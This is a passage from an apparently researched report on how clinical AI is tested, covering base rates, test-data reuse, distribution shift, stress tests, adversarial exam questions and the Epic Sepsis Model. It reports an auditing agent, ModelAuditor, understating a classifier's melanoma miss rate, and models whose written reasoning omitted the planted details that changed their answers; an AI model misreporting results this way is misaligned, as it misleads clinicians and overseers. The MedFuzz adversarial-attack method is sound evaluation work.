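| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (enriched test data) | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

The model is the same in every row. To keep 47% of its alerts correct where only 2% of patients have sepsis, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.8%. However, patients without an alert are less likely to have sepsis where it is rarer. About 2.4% of them have it when the overall frequency is 10%, compared with about 0.5% when it is 2%.

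A hospital that knows its own sepsis rate can do this calculation without a new trial if only that rate differs from the original trial (prior probability shift). Milder disease or different monitors could also change sensitivity and specificity.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an inadequate version of the alert has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tests ten inadequate versions, each on fresh patients, the chance that at least one passes is

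1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A reviewer who sees only the successful report cannot tell that this happened. Suppose an adequate product passes 90% of the time and an inadequate one passes 5% of the time. A pass on a single attempt is then 18 times as likely from the adequate product. If the company can try ten times and report only a pass, the adequate product is almost certain to produce one and the inadequate product has a 40% chance, so a pass is only 2.5 times as likely from the adequate product.

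Testing on new patients is expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse their test data. *Data Gluttony* (2025) shows that errors are independent when each test has its own sample, but that reusing a sample can make them correlated. If the patients in a reused sample are unusually easy cases, several bad versions may pass. For ten similar versions chosen in advance, this correlation would usually lower the chance of at least one wrong pass below 40%, but it also makes several wrong passes together more likely. Reuse is a bigger problem when the developer uses each result to design the next version.

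Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated such a developer. Several of them worked at the FDA, and their subject was updates to a model already in use, though the same problem arises before approval. The simulated model was already as good as it could be, so every change made it worse. The developer nudged its irrelevant inputs one at a time, learned only whether each change passed, and pushed further in any direction that worked. After 50 changes tested on the same 100 cases, there was a 75% chance that at least one inferior version had passed. The tests indicated that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.)

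The simplest statistical remedy is to divide the permitted error among the attempts. If the company fixes ten versions in advance, it could give each a test with a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing it, which keeps the total chance of a wrong pass at or below 5%. If it designs each version after seeing the previous result, each pass or fail can lead to a different next version, so ten attempts create 1,023 possible tests. Dividing the 5% among all of them makes it very hard for a good version to pass.

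Feng and colleagues developed less wasteful corrections. When a version passes, these corrections transfer its share of the permitted error to later versions, and they account for how similar the versions are. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases, 15 attempts and mostly beneficial updates, the standard correction approved two updates on average and their best method approved 5.5. In the overfitting simulation, every corrected method kept the chance of a wrong approval at its 10% target.

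Sealing the test data prevents developers from tuning a model to them. The FDA's imaging guidance recommends separate, sequestered test data and discourages reuse. A company that does reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing database, limit how often each case appears and keep developers from seeing individual results. Higher scores on public tests than on private ones are a common sign of tuning. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports that AI agents' average scores on a set of planning tests were 11.3 points lower on private cases than on public ones, although the private cases may also have been harder.

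Sealed data alone are not enough, because an inadequate product still has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if each attempt uses a new sealed dataset. The company also has to fix its criteria in advance, since choosing the best of ten performance measures afterwards is much like testing ten versions. And it has to report every attempt, so that a reviewer can correct for how many there were. The FDA guidance recommends that developers choose the scoring method and the main measures before they collect the data, and that they keep an audit trail that includes results they did not report to the agency. But developers are not required to follow these recommendations, and they keep the records themselves.

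### The population behind the figures

A company could follow all of this advice and still know very little about the rural hospital. Suppose one city patient in 1,000 has no recent blood results, and the alert fails on every such patient. A random sample of 300 city patients has a 74% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the test gives an upper limit of 1% for the failure rate, which is correct for the city, where the true rate is 0.1%. But if 40% of patients at the rural hospital have no recent results, the alert fails there 40% of the time.

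Kaur argues more generally that a clean result on one distribution places no upper limit on the failure rate under another unless some assumption links the two. The failures could all occur in cases that are almost absent from the test but very common in use. Testing more city patients would eventually reveal that such cases exist, but it would not remove the problem.

One way to link the test result to the new hospital is to limit how much the population can change. If no kind of case is more than k times as common at the new hospital as in the test population, the failure rate there is at most k times the old one. With an upper limit of 1% in the city and k = 2, the new limit is 2%. In the example with missing results, k is 400, which makes the guarantee useless. If we instead assume that the two distributions differ by at most a fraction δ of their total probability, the new limit is the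 old one plus δ, so a 1% limit and a δ of 5% give 6%.

These guarantees are mathematically sound, but k and δ have to cover everything that affects whether the alert fails. The company can compare ages and blood pressures from the two hospitals, but not something that neither hospital records, such as how often a nurse repeats an odd measurement. The bound is therefore another premise of the safety case and needs its own evidence.

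Developers can instead limit the claim to the conditions of the test. Developers of self-driving cars specify the roads, weather and traffic in which the car is supposed to work, called its operational design domain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that such a domain is part of the claim, and that extending the claim requires further evidence. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to trials, asking researchers to state the population, task, organisational setting and AI implementation that their findings cover.

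### Open-ended conversation

For a sepsis alert, the target population is at least clear, because a hospital can list its adult inpatients and draw a random sample. The target population is harder to define for a chatbot that answers patients' questions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) includes this problem in a wider argument that predictive accuracy alone does not justify relying on an AI system. It argues that regulators should also ask about external validity, meaning whether the evidence extends to the people, circumstances and working practices involved when the system is used.

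Mukundan and colleagues argue that being able to define a probability distribution over all possible conversations does not make it a good description of future ones. What a user types depends on the person, the screen, the setting and the chatbot's previous answers. If a new version asks about chest pain first, patients will reply with different information, so old conversations are no longer a sample of the conversations patients will have with the new version. Without a good reason to think that test conversations resemble future ones, an average test score cannot guarantee how the chatbot will perform in use.

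Test results can also depend on the interface, even when the underlying model stays the same. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) finds that scores measured through a programming interface (API) are an unreliable guide to how the chatbot people use will perform. A developer that tests a model through an API but sells it as a chatbot needs to show that the difference is harmless.

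*FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, describes an FDA discussion paper warning that generative AI may have too many possible inputs and outputs for representative testing "to be practical". RAPS also reports that the FDA's Aldo Badano told an advisory meeting that open-ended inputs and outputs are an obstacle to defining a product's intended use. The number of possible inputs does not by itself prevent testers from estimating an average failure rate. If they can draw 300 independent cases at random, the rule of three works however large the population is. Mukundan and colleagues identify a harder problem, that there may be no well-supported population to draw from.

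Their argument still allows statistical claims in a bounded workflow. For example, a hospital could run a supervised pilot in which a chatbot collects symptoms before appointments, then check a random sample of the conversations. The sample would support an upper limit on the failure rate for the same version, interface and kind of patient, as long as people keep using the chatbot the same way.

Elsewhere, Mukundan and colleagues recommend tests on specified scenarios, which support narrower claims. Suppose a tester gives the chatbot one scripted description of a heart attack 300 times, in separate conversations, and it advises emergency care every time. The rule of three does apply here, because only the chatbot's randomness varies between conversations. For that script and version, the failure rate is probably below 1%. The result does not measure how often real patients with heart attacks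 would get the right advice, since many would describe their symptoms differently. Testing 200 scripts would cover more situations, but only ones the tester thought of. A failure, however, proves that the chatbot can give dangerous advice in at least one plausible situation.

Mukundan and colleagues cite a study by Draelos and colleagues that shows this limit. Physicians assessed four public chatbots' answers to 222 medical questions, 888 answers in all, and judged between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. This result is good evidence of a problem, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbots give unsafe advice in ordinary use.

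Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case to connect evidence to permitted use. If the evidence supports only a limited use, the regulator should allow only that use and require the interface and staff procedures to reflect the limits. If a material assumption fails, the institution should suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions. They acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the proposal improves decisions in practice.

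### A guarantee tested outside its assumptions

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured what happens when a statistical guarantee is applied to a different population. They built a system that checks medical summaries written by a language model. A second model scores each sentence, and the system flags those that the source may not support (hallucinations). It also points the clinician to important source sentences that the summary may have left out (omissions).

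The hallucination guarantee concerns the share of documents that contain at least one hallucination the system failed to flag. Bedi and colleagues set a target of at most 15%. They take n labelled documents and choose the setting that flags the fewest sentences while satisfying

(number of documents with an unflagged hallucination + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.15

The extra 1 allows for the next, unseen document. With 350 labelled documents, at most 51 may contain an unflagged hallucination. The average risk for a new document is then no more than 15%, however the language model works internally. This holds only if the new document is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that shuffling it in among them would not change the probabilities, as when all are drawn at random from the same hospital's records.

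For omissions, the guarantee again sets a limit of 15%, with 95% confidence, on the average fraction of missed sentences that the system fails to flag. It assumes that the documents are independent and come from the same population. It requires at least 19 labelled documents, because a system with a 15% failure rate would have a 5.4% chance of a perfect result on 18 (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.054), which is above the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

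When Bedi and colleagues met the assumptions, both controls worked. Across five collections of documents, including doctor–patient conversations, radiology reports and discharge summaries, the average hallucination risk ranged from 5.7% to 12.8% and the average omission risk from 2.0% to 10.4%.

They then deliberately broke the assumptions. For omissions, they set the thresholds on one collection and applied them to another. The risk stayed within 15% in 19 of 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other, from a private set of discharge summaries to hospital-course summaries. They also set thresholds on short documents and tested on long ones, and vice versa. Omission risk stayed below the target every time, but hallucination risk reached 17.5% on long discharge summaries when the thresholds came from short ones. Longer summaries give the model more chances to make an error that the system misses.

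These breaches are small, and the results are encouraging for this system, but they do not extend the guarantee to a sixth collection. The omission thresholds mostly held because they had started well below 15%, which left a margin to absorb the shift. Bedi and colleagues measured that margin only for differences between their own collections. They gave no bound on future shifts and recommended recalibrating the system for each new setting.

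The choice of labels may matter even more. Another language model decided which sentences counted as errors, so the guarantee covers errors as that model defined them. When two clinicians relabelled 15 of the conversation summaries, the omission risk was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. In a deliberately pessimistic simulation, Bedi and colleagues left hallucinations out of the calibration labels where the scoring model was also likely to miss them, and the risk on discharge summaries rose to 27.1%. The clinician sample was small and the simulation extreme, but 21.0% and 27.1% are both higher than any risk that resulted from changing the collection or length.

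The guarantee is also an average over documents, so it would allow a 5% risk in three-quarters of them and 45% in the rest. The 15% limit applies to the fraction of omissions, so most summaries can still be incomplete after the clinician has checked the flags. In the three collections of long documents, between 56% and 94% of documents still had at least one unflagged omission, even though meeting the target there already required showing the clinician 62–72% of the source sentences.

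To get the guarantee for its own notes, a hospital would have to label a sample of them and set the thresholds again. Bedi and colleagues found that 50 to 100 documents brought the clinicians' workload close to what the full calibration set achieved. That is a small sample compared with 4,900 patients per subgroup, but the hospital would have to repeat the process whenever its notes changed substantially.

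## Experiments that deliberately change the inputs

A developer can test how its system handles unfamiliar data without waiting for a new hospital to use it. It can alter the test records, or keep one type of patient or machine out of the training data, and measure the result offline, where a wrong answer harms nobody. These experiments cost little, but somebody has to think of the changes, and an invented change may not resemble anything that happens on a ward.

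### One test from start to finish

Suppose the sepsis company wants to know whether its alert will work with older blood pressure monitors. The test has five steps, illustrated here with invented numbers.

1. Choose a change from the hazard list. One listed hazard is a missed case of sepsis, and a monitor that misreads low blood pressure could cause one. The company tries old and new monitors on the same patients and finds that they differ by up to 8 mmHg in either direction.
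2. Fix the acceptance criteria. Before running anything, the company decides that the alert must still catch 75% of cases and wrongly flag at most 15% of other patients when readings are off by this much. It also requires at least 65% detection in every age group.
3. Build the altered data. The company takes held-back records that include 246 sepsis cases and gives each patient a random error of up to 8 mmHg. The error stays the same for all of a patient's readings, because patients usually stay on one monitor.
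4. Measure the fall and the worst group. The alert caught 197 cases (80%) on the original records. On the altered ones it misses 20 of those and catches 5 that it had missed before, which makes 182 (74%). Among patients over 85, it catches only 60%.
5. Trace the failure to a claim. The safety case relied on the claim that the test data represent the intended use. That claim now lacks support for hospitals with older monitors, so the company has to calibrate the readings there or exclude those monitors, and then test again on fresh records.

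The same patients appear in both versions of the data, which makes a fall easier to detect. If b patients go from caught to missed, c go the other way and n is the total, the fall is (b − c)/n and its 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The fall here is 6.1 percentage points, give or take 3.9. If the company had compared two separate groups of 246 patients, the margin would have been about 7.4 points, and a fall of this size could easily have been due to chance.

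The result for the worst-performing group needs more caution, because it tends to understate how well the product works in that group. Suppose an alert catches 80% of cases in each of eight age and sex groups, and the test includes 40 cases from each. Over repeated tests, the lowest of the eight observed figures would average about 71% through chance alone. A company that finds a weak group should therefore check it on new patients before redesigning the product or dismissing the result as noise.

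An altered dataset must also reproduce the pattern of a change accurately. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends testing a system under several patterns of missing data. Blood results might be missing at random because a network connection drops. They might be missing more often in younger patients, and age is one of the alert's inputs. Or they might be missing because a doctor thought the patient looked well, so that whether a result is missing depends on the unmeasured value itself. Deleting results at random reproduces only the first of these patterns. The paper also recommends training on older records and testing on newer ones, and deciding in advance what the system will do if a whole source of data is unavailable. It is a checklist and reports no experiment, so it does not show how many flaws these tests would catch.

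### Deciding what to test

The company in the example tested one change, but there are hundreds of others. Xian and colleagues propose that developers work from a robustness specification, which lists in advance the conditions that matter most for a particular task. Each entry should pair a way the input can degrade with the aspect of performance that needs protecting.

This differs from a common method in machine-learning research, which searches for the most damaging input within some mathematical distance of the original, such as any text that differs by a few characters. That method can support formal guarantees, but it may turn up inputs that no user would produce. Xian and colleagues would give priority to misspellings and swapped medical terms for a model that reads health records, and to common scanner artefacts for a model that reads brain scans.

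One sketched specification is for a chatbot that helps people choose over-the-counter medicines. It covers conversations of up to 12 turns, missing patient information, dosage limits, drug interactions, typing errors and questions about drugs that do not exist. Another is for software that drafts reports on MRI scans. It covers scanners from the four largest vendors, comparisons of up to five images, and pictures that are not MRI scans. Both define when the system may or should refuse. For example, the chatbot must turn down requests for prescription drugs, and the MRI software may decline a very poor image. Without such rules, a tester could easily count a sensible refusal as an error.

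Neither specification includes a pass mark. Each requires only that the system "has been extensively tested" under the listed conditions, so a company could run every test, do badly and still claim to have followed it. Xian and colleagues want specifications to inform numerical risk thresholds and safety cases, but have not tried this on a product. Their survey of more than 50 biomedical models suggests that tests using deliberate changes are rare. Only 5.9% of the models (about three) had tests on shifted data, and 3.9% (about two) had tests on synthetic data.

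### An automated audit of medical image models

Cost is one possible reason. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, a tool meant to reduce this cost for models that classify medical images. ModelAuditor is a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) connected to testing software. A developer supplies a trained model and some sample images, and describes where doctors will use the model. Two copies of the language model debate which performance measures to use and which of 22 simulated changes to apply, such as different lighting, blur or rotation. The software then runs the tests, and the language model writes a report and suggests changes to the training. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 US cents, not counting any retraining.

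Kuhn and Buettner first audited a melanoma classifier that had done very well in a 2020 competition. They told the tool that rural clinics would use it with smartphone cameras. The audit found three weaknesses:

- Modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas detected from 59% to 47%.
- The classifier worked best when the lesion was centred and slightly enlarged.
- Its stated confidence was often too high.

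The classifier's AUC was more than 15% lower on an outside collection of images with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions. This fits the warnings, but the outside images differed in several ways at once, so it is unclear which weakness caused the drop.

The written report's summary warned that the classifier would miss "every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. This was a serious mistake, because the classifier detected only 47% of melanomas under that lighting and so would miss more than half. It missed 41% even on the unaltered images. A clinic that read only the summary would have underestimated the danger.

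In their main experiment, Kuhn and Buettner trained four standard image networks for each of three clinical tasks and tested them on data from elsewhere. The first task was to find cancer in lymph-node slides from a hospital that stains its tissue differently. The second was to detect 14 findings on chest X-rays from different hospitals and machines. The third was to classify skin lesions from a practice in Australia after training on lesions photographed in Vienna. They compared training on unaltered images, on images altered by a generic recipe called AutoAugment, and on images altered as ModelAuditor had suggested. The table gives averages over the four networks, calculated from Kuhn and Buettner's results.

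| Scenario and measure, on data from elsewhere | Unaltered training images | Generic alterations | ModelAuditor's alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node slides, balanced accuracy | 86.1% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 0.742 | 0.773 | 0.776 |
| Skin lesions, AUC | 0.785 | 0.730 | 0.809 |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on patients with the condition and on those without it.)

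According to the abstract, ModelAuditor's suggestions recovered 15–25% of the performance lost to the shift, but in the detailed results for the lymph-node slides they recovered 29–70% of the lost balanced accuracy, depending on the network. The largest gain was 14.7 percentage points, so the abstract's range may reflect a confusion between percentage points and shares of the loss. The generic recipe recovered 28–52%, and on chest X-rays it did almost as well as the tailored one. The tailored advice was clearly better only on skin lesions, because the generic recipe made three of the four networks worse there.

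Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that the tool handles only images and that no catalogue of simulated changes can be complete. They also did not measure how often the tool raises false alarms. With 22 changes to choose from, an audit will nearly always find something that hurts performance, and a developer needs to know which findings justify a redesign.

### Models that tie on the ordinary test

The results of even a careful stress test may not hold after a company retrains the model, because training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines a network's starting values and the order in which it processes the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly from Google, reported in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that changing the seed alone could produce models with the same ordinary test score but quite different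 weaknesses. They call the problem underspecification because the training data and the ordinary test do not contain enough information to determine how the model will behave elsewhere.

They illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not its two parts. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits β = 0.4 with D = 5, and it fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 equally well. Yet the model predicts a peak with about 15% of the population infected at once if people are infectious for five days, and about 30% if it is ten. More early data of the same kind would barely help to choose between them.

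D'Amour and colleagues took the same approach to diabetic eye disease, training ten models that differed only in their random seed for the last stage of training. The models performed about equally on images from familiar cameras. On a camera type absent from training, their AUCs varied more than the smaller sample could easily explain. Two models with nearly identical probability estimates on the familiar cameras also gave clearly different estimates on the new type.

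They also trained ten models to recognise skin conditions and compared their accuracy by skin type. The gaps between models looked wide for several types. To see how much of this was noise, they shuffled the skin-type labels at random and measured the gaps again. The variation looked larger than chance would explain for only one skin type, a fairly dark one with 798 images. They describe that result as exploratory.

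The closest case to the sepsis alert was a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on data from US veterans' hospitals, using three network designs with five random seeds each. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point scale. They then moved every patient's record to a different time of day and deleted all blood tests outside a basic panel. Scores fell and varied more between versions, and two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions for mostly different patients.

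The alterations tested whether the models relied on hospital routine, such as the hour at which staff order tests, which can differ between hospitals. Some of the fall in performance was legitimate, because kidney function does vary over the day and the deleted tests contained real information about patients. But a version trained without the time of day did equally well on the ordinary test, which suggests that the developers could have removed that dependence without worsening performance.

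In a safety case, a company therefore cannot carry a stress test result over to a retrained version, even if the data and code are identical. But if twenty random seeds produce twenty models with equal average accuracy, the company can choose the one that performs best when blood results are missing, provided it confirms the choice on fresh records.

D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, called for a stress-testing protocol for any machine-learning system intended for real-world use. Later work has mostly extended the statistics. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulation to estimate how much more evidence researchers need to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another when they account for variation between random seeds.

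*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for groups of patients on whom different clinical models disagree. Comparing two types of model flagged 5.7% of groups. With five models, at least one pair disagreed on 42.4%. Part of that rise is expected because five models make ten pairs, each of which could disagree. Some of the five also did not meet the study's standard for near-equal performance. The ranking of groups in one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.03) with the ranking in another, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to list the vulnerable groups in advance.

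### Altered exam questions for language models

Language models now do so well on standard medical exams that their scores barely differ. On 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores of 95.6% to 97.2% for GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers have therefore changed the questions to test whether the models' knowledge is sound.

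*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) added misleading details about patients to 1,181 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The language model GPT-4 rewrote each question to try to make another model answer incorrectly, without changing the correct answer. It could add only facts about the patient, such as income, origin or habits, that appeal to a stereotype. If the other model still answered correctly, GPT-4 read its reasoning and tried again, up to five times.

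In one example, a six-year-old boy has sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added to the question that his family was poor, used herbal remedies and came from a region where a different blood disorder, haemoglobin C, is common. The other model then changed its answer to haemoglobin C. Some of these additions are more than stereotypes. Where a family comes from is real evidence about an inherited disease, even if the blood tests in this question outweigh it. An altered question is a fair test only if experts agree that the correct answer has not changed, but doctors reviewed only a small selection of the successful attacks.

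All seven models became less accurate, but GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to the human average of 76.6% after five attempts by the attacker. Because the attacker keeps trying until it succeeds, the final accuracy reflects harsher conditions than everyday use. Ness and colleagues also checked a handful of striking cases by writing 30 harmless additions of the same length and structure as the misleading ones. The misleading version was clearly more damaging than the harmless ones in only one case. In some of the other apparent successes, the model may have been unsure of the answer anyway.

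More troublingly, in roughly 10–20% of the cases where GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 changed to a wrong answer, the model's written reasoning did not mention any of the added details. A doctor reading it would have had no hint of what had gone wrong.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a simpler change. They took 100 exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Accuracy on those 68 questions fell for all six models:

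| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% | 26–37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

(The article's text and table disagree about which of the three models in the middle row had which result.)

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. That is plausible, but the altered questions are also harder, because choosing "none" requires ruling out every other option rather than just finding the best one. The study did not give the altered questions to doctors, whose scores might have fallen too. The difference between models is more informative, since they all faced the same change. Scores fell much less for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models designed to reason at length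 before answering, than for the others.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested newer models on questions with medical images. When they removed the images from 743 questions based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68%. On 1,141 questions based on the journal *JAMA*, it fell only from 87% to 83%, so most of those questions barely tested image reading. For closer study, they chose 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. The table gives accuracy before and after each change.

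| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed | 66% → 38% | 67% → 37% | 62% → 38% | 46% → 3% |
| Options reordered, image present | 66% → 71% | 67% → 70% | 62% → 64% | 46% → 47% |
| Options reordered, no image | 38% → 32% | 37% → 33% | 38% → 31% | 3% → 1% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option (40 questions) | 83% → 52% | 81% → 48% | 77% → 53% | 37% → 42% |

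Three models scored well above chance on questions that they should not have been able to answer without the image. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of these public questions or learned which answers tend to be right. GPT-4o scored 3% because it usually refused to answer, which is the better behaviour for a clinical product. But every prompt told the model to reply only with an option, which discouraged refusal and partly explains the other models' guesses. A developer should repeat the test with prompts that allow the model to decline before treating the guesses as a defeater.

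Gu and colleagues also write in the abstract that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes". Their results on reordering are weaker than this claim. After the answer options were reordered, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without images and eight more right with them. Gu and colleagues read the fall as a sign of shortcuts and mention chance as a likely reason for the rise, although the two changes are about the same size. Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out, so the number of individual answers that changed would be a better measure.

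Swapping the images lowered the accuracy of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 by 24 to 33 points, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. In each of those 40 questions, the new image made a formerly wrong option correct, so a model that read images well should have changed its answer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. A fall of about 30 points is too large to be chance even with 40 questions, but without doctors' scores on both sets, the effect of poor image reading cannot be separated from that of harder images.

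These percentages are already dated. The newest models in the three studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have successors, and the reasoning models' smaller losses suggest that at least some of the weaknesses were shrinking by 2025. More recent work tends to change the form of the test instead of the wording. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* (2026) describes a study at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, that tested 21 language models during 2025 by giving them 29 cases in stages. According to Technology Networks, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information, but the models did consistently poorly at the earlier step of listing possible diagnoses to investigate. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a benchmark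 that can generate new questions whenever the old ones become familiar. This addresses the problem of memorised questions, but the benchmark still relies on exam questions.

### Whether artificial changes predict real failures

The strongest evidence that simulated changes matter outside the laboratory comes from ModelAuditor's retraining experiment. After retraining on artificially altered lymph-node images, all four networks did better on images from a real hospital that was not in their training data. The generic recipe produced most of the gain, so this result mainly supports training on varied images. The skin-lesion result gives some support to the audit's more specific diagnosis, because performance rose or fell depending on which alterations were used.

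In the same study, Kuhn and Buettner retrained one of the lymph-node networks and had a fresh copy of the tool audit it. According to the new report, the network could now "perform consistently with different scanning equipment and preparation methods". Its balanced accuracy at the held-out hospital had risen from 73.8% to 88.4%, but this was still nearly ten points below the 98.1% it achieved on slides from familiar hospitals, a gap that a developer relying on the audit would not have expected.

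Performance on one artificial test is also a poor predictor of performance on another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 classifiers of everyday images that differed only in their random seed, and found that accuracy on one kind of corrupted image barely predicted accuracy on another. They found much the same among 100 language models, except where two tests were near-duplicates, such as two sets of spelling errors. The models in each group had similar scores on ordinary test data, and the correlations could well be stronger among models of very different quality.

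Artificial changes can also exaggerate differences between models. The standard deviation in accuracy across the 50 classifiers was 2.4 percentage points on heavily pixelated images, but only 0.2 points on real photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, and 0.1 points on the ordinary test. A company that chose between two models by their results on extreme pixelation might be relying on a difference that would never affect patients.

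The exam studies are even further from hospital work, where clinicians don't get five answers to choose from. None of the three studies checked whether the models whose scores fell most on altered questions also made more mistakes in care. Ness and colleagues say that nobody should use MedFuzz to prove a model safe. It is more reasonable to use it to find specific failures, such as a diagnosis that changes with a patient's income, which a developer can then look for in realistic records.

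So a failure is usually more informative than a pass, as long as the change is realistic. If the alert fails when blood pressures vary by as much as the company measured on real monitors, hospitals with those monitors will probably have the same problem. If it passes, the company has dealt with one doubt about monitors but learned almost nothing about laboratory hours. The measurement in step 1 therefore deserves as much effort as the test.

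Developers could also check how far to trust their simulations by using their artificial tests to predict, before each external validation, how much performance will fall at the new hospital. They could then compare the prediction with the actual fall. Kuhn and Buettner checked whether the kinds of weakness matched, but not whether the simulated falls were the right size. After a dozen hospitals, a regulator would learn more about the value of artificial tests from a record of these comparisons than from another list of ways to make a model fail.

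## Clinical systems tested at new hospitals and in use

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals across the United States. Its Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, runs inside that software and uses a weighted formula to calculate a risk score from each patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020.

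### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic's fact sheet gave its sepsis prediction model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 (a coin flip would score 0.5), according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At the alert threshold studied, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

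Epic disputed the findings, saying that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

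Timing probably mattered too, because the model's inputs included antibiotics. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics in the morning, the score may rise that afternoon, and a billing code may later confirm the diagnosis. Over the whole stay this looks like a success, even though the alert came too late to help. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that appeared after clinicians had intervened.

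A regulator could have asked for this test before the model went on sale. It needed only old records, a clinical definition of sepsis and a rule about which scores to count. Testing at a new hospital would not have been enough without that definition and rule. If the test had defined sepsis by billing codes and counted late scores, the model might have looked nearly as good at Michigan as on Epic's fact sheet.

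Epic had no publicly known FDA clearance for the model at the time, and the FDA guidance treating sepsis alarms as devices came later. The case therefore shows what can happen when hospitals buy a system that apparently no regulator has reviewed, not that a regulator's tests missed the flaw. In Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), Singh called for more regulatory oversight of clinical software.

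*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations of the model, where 0.47 is slightly worse than ranking patients at random. The poor result at Michigan was therefore not simply bad luck.

### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version is trained on each hospital's own records and predicts sepsis by the 2016 definition, Sepsis-3. These changes address the first version's use of billing codes to define sepsis and its lack of tuning to each hospital.

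Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed this version through 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, starting when each system switched it on. The old version kept running silently for comparison. The new version performed better at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare sites, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

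| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
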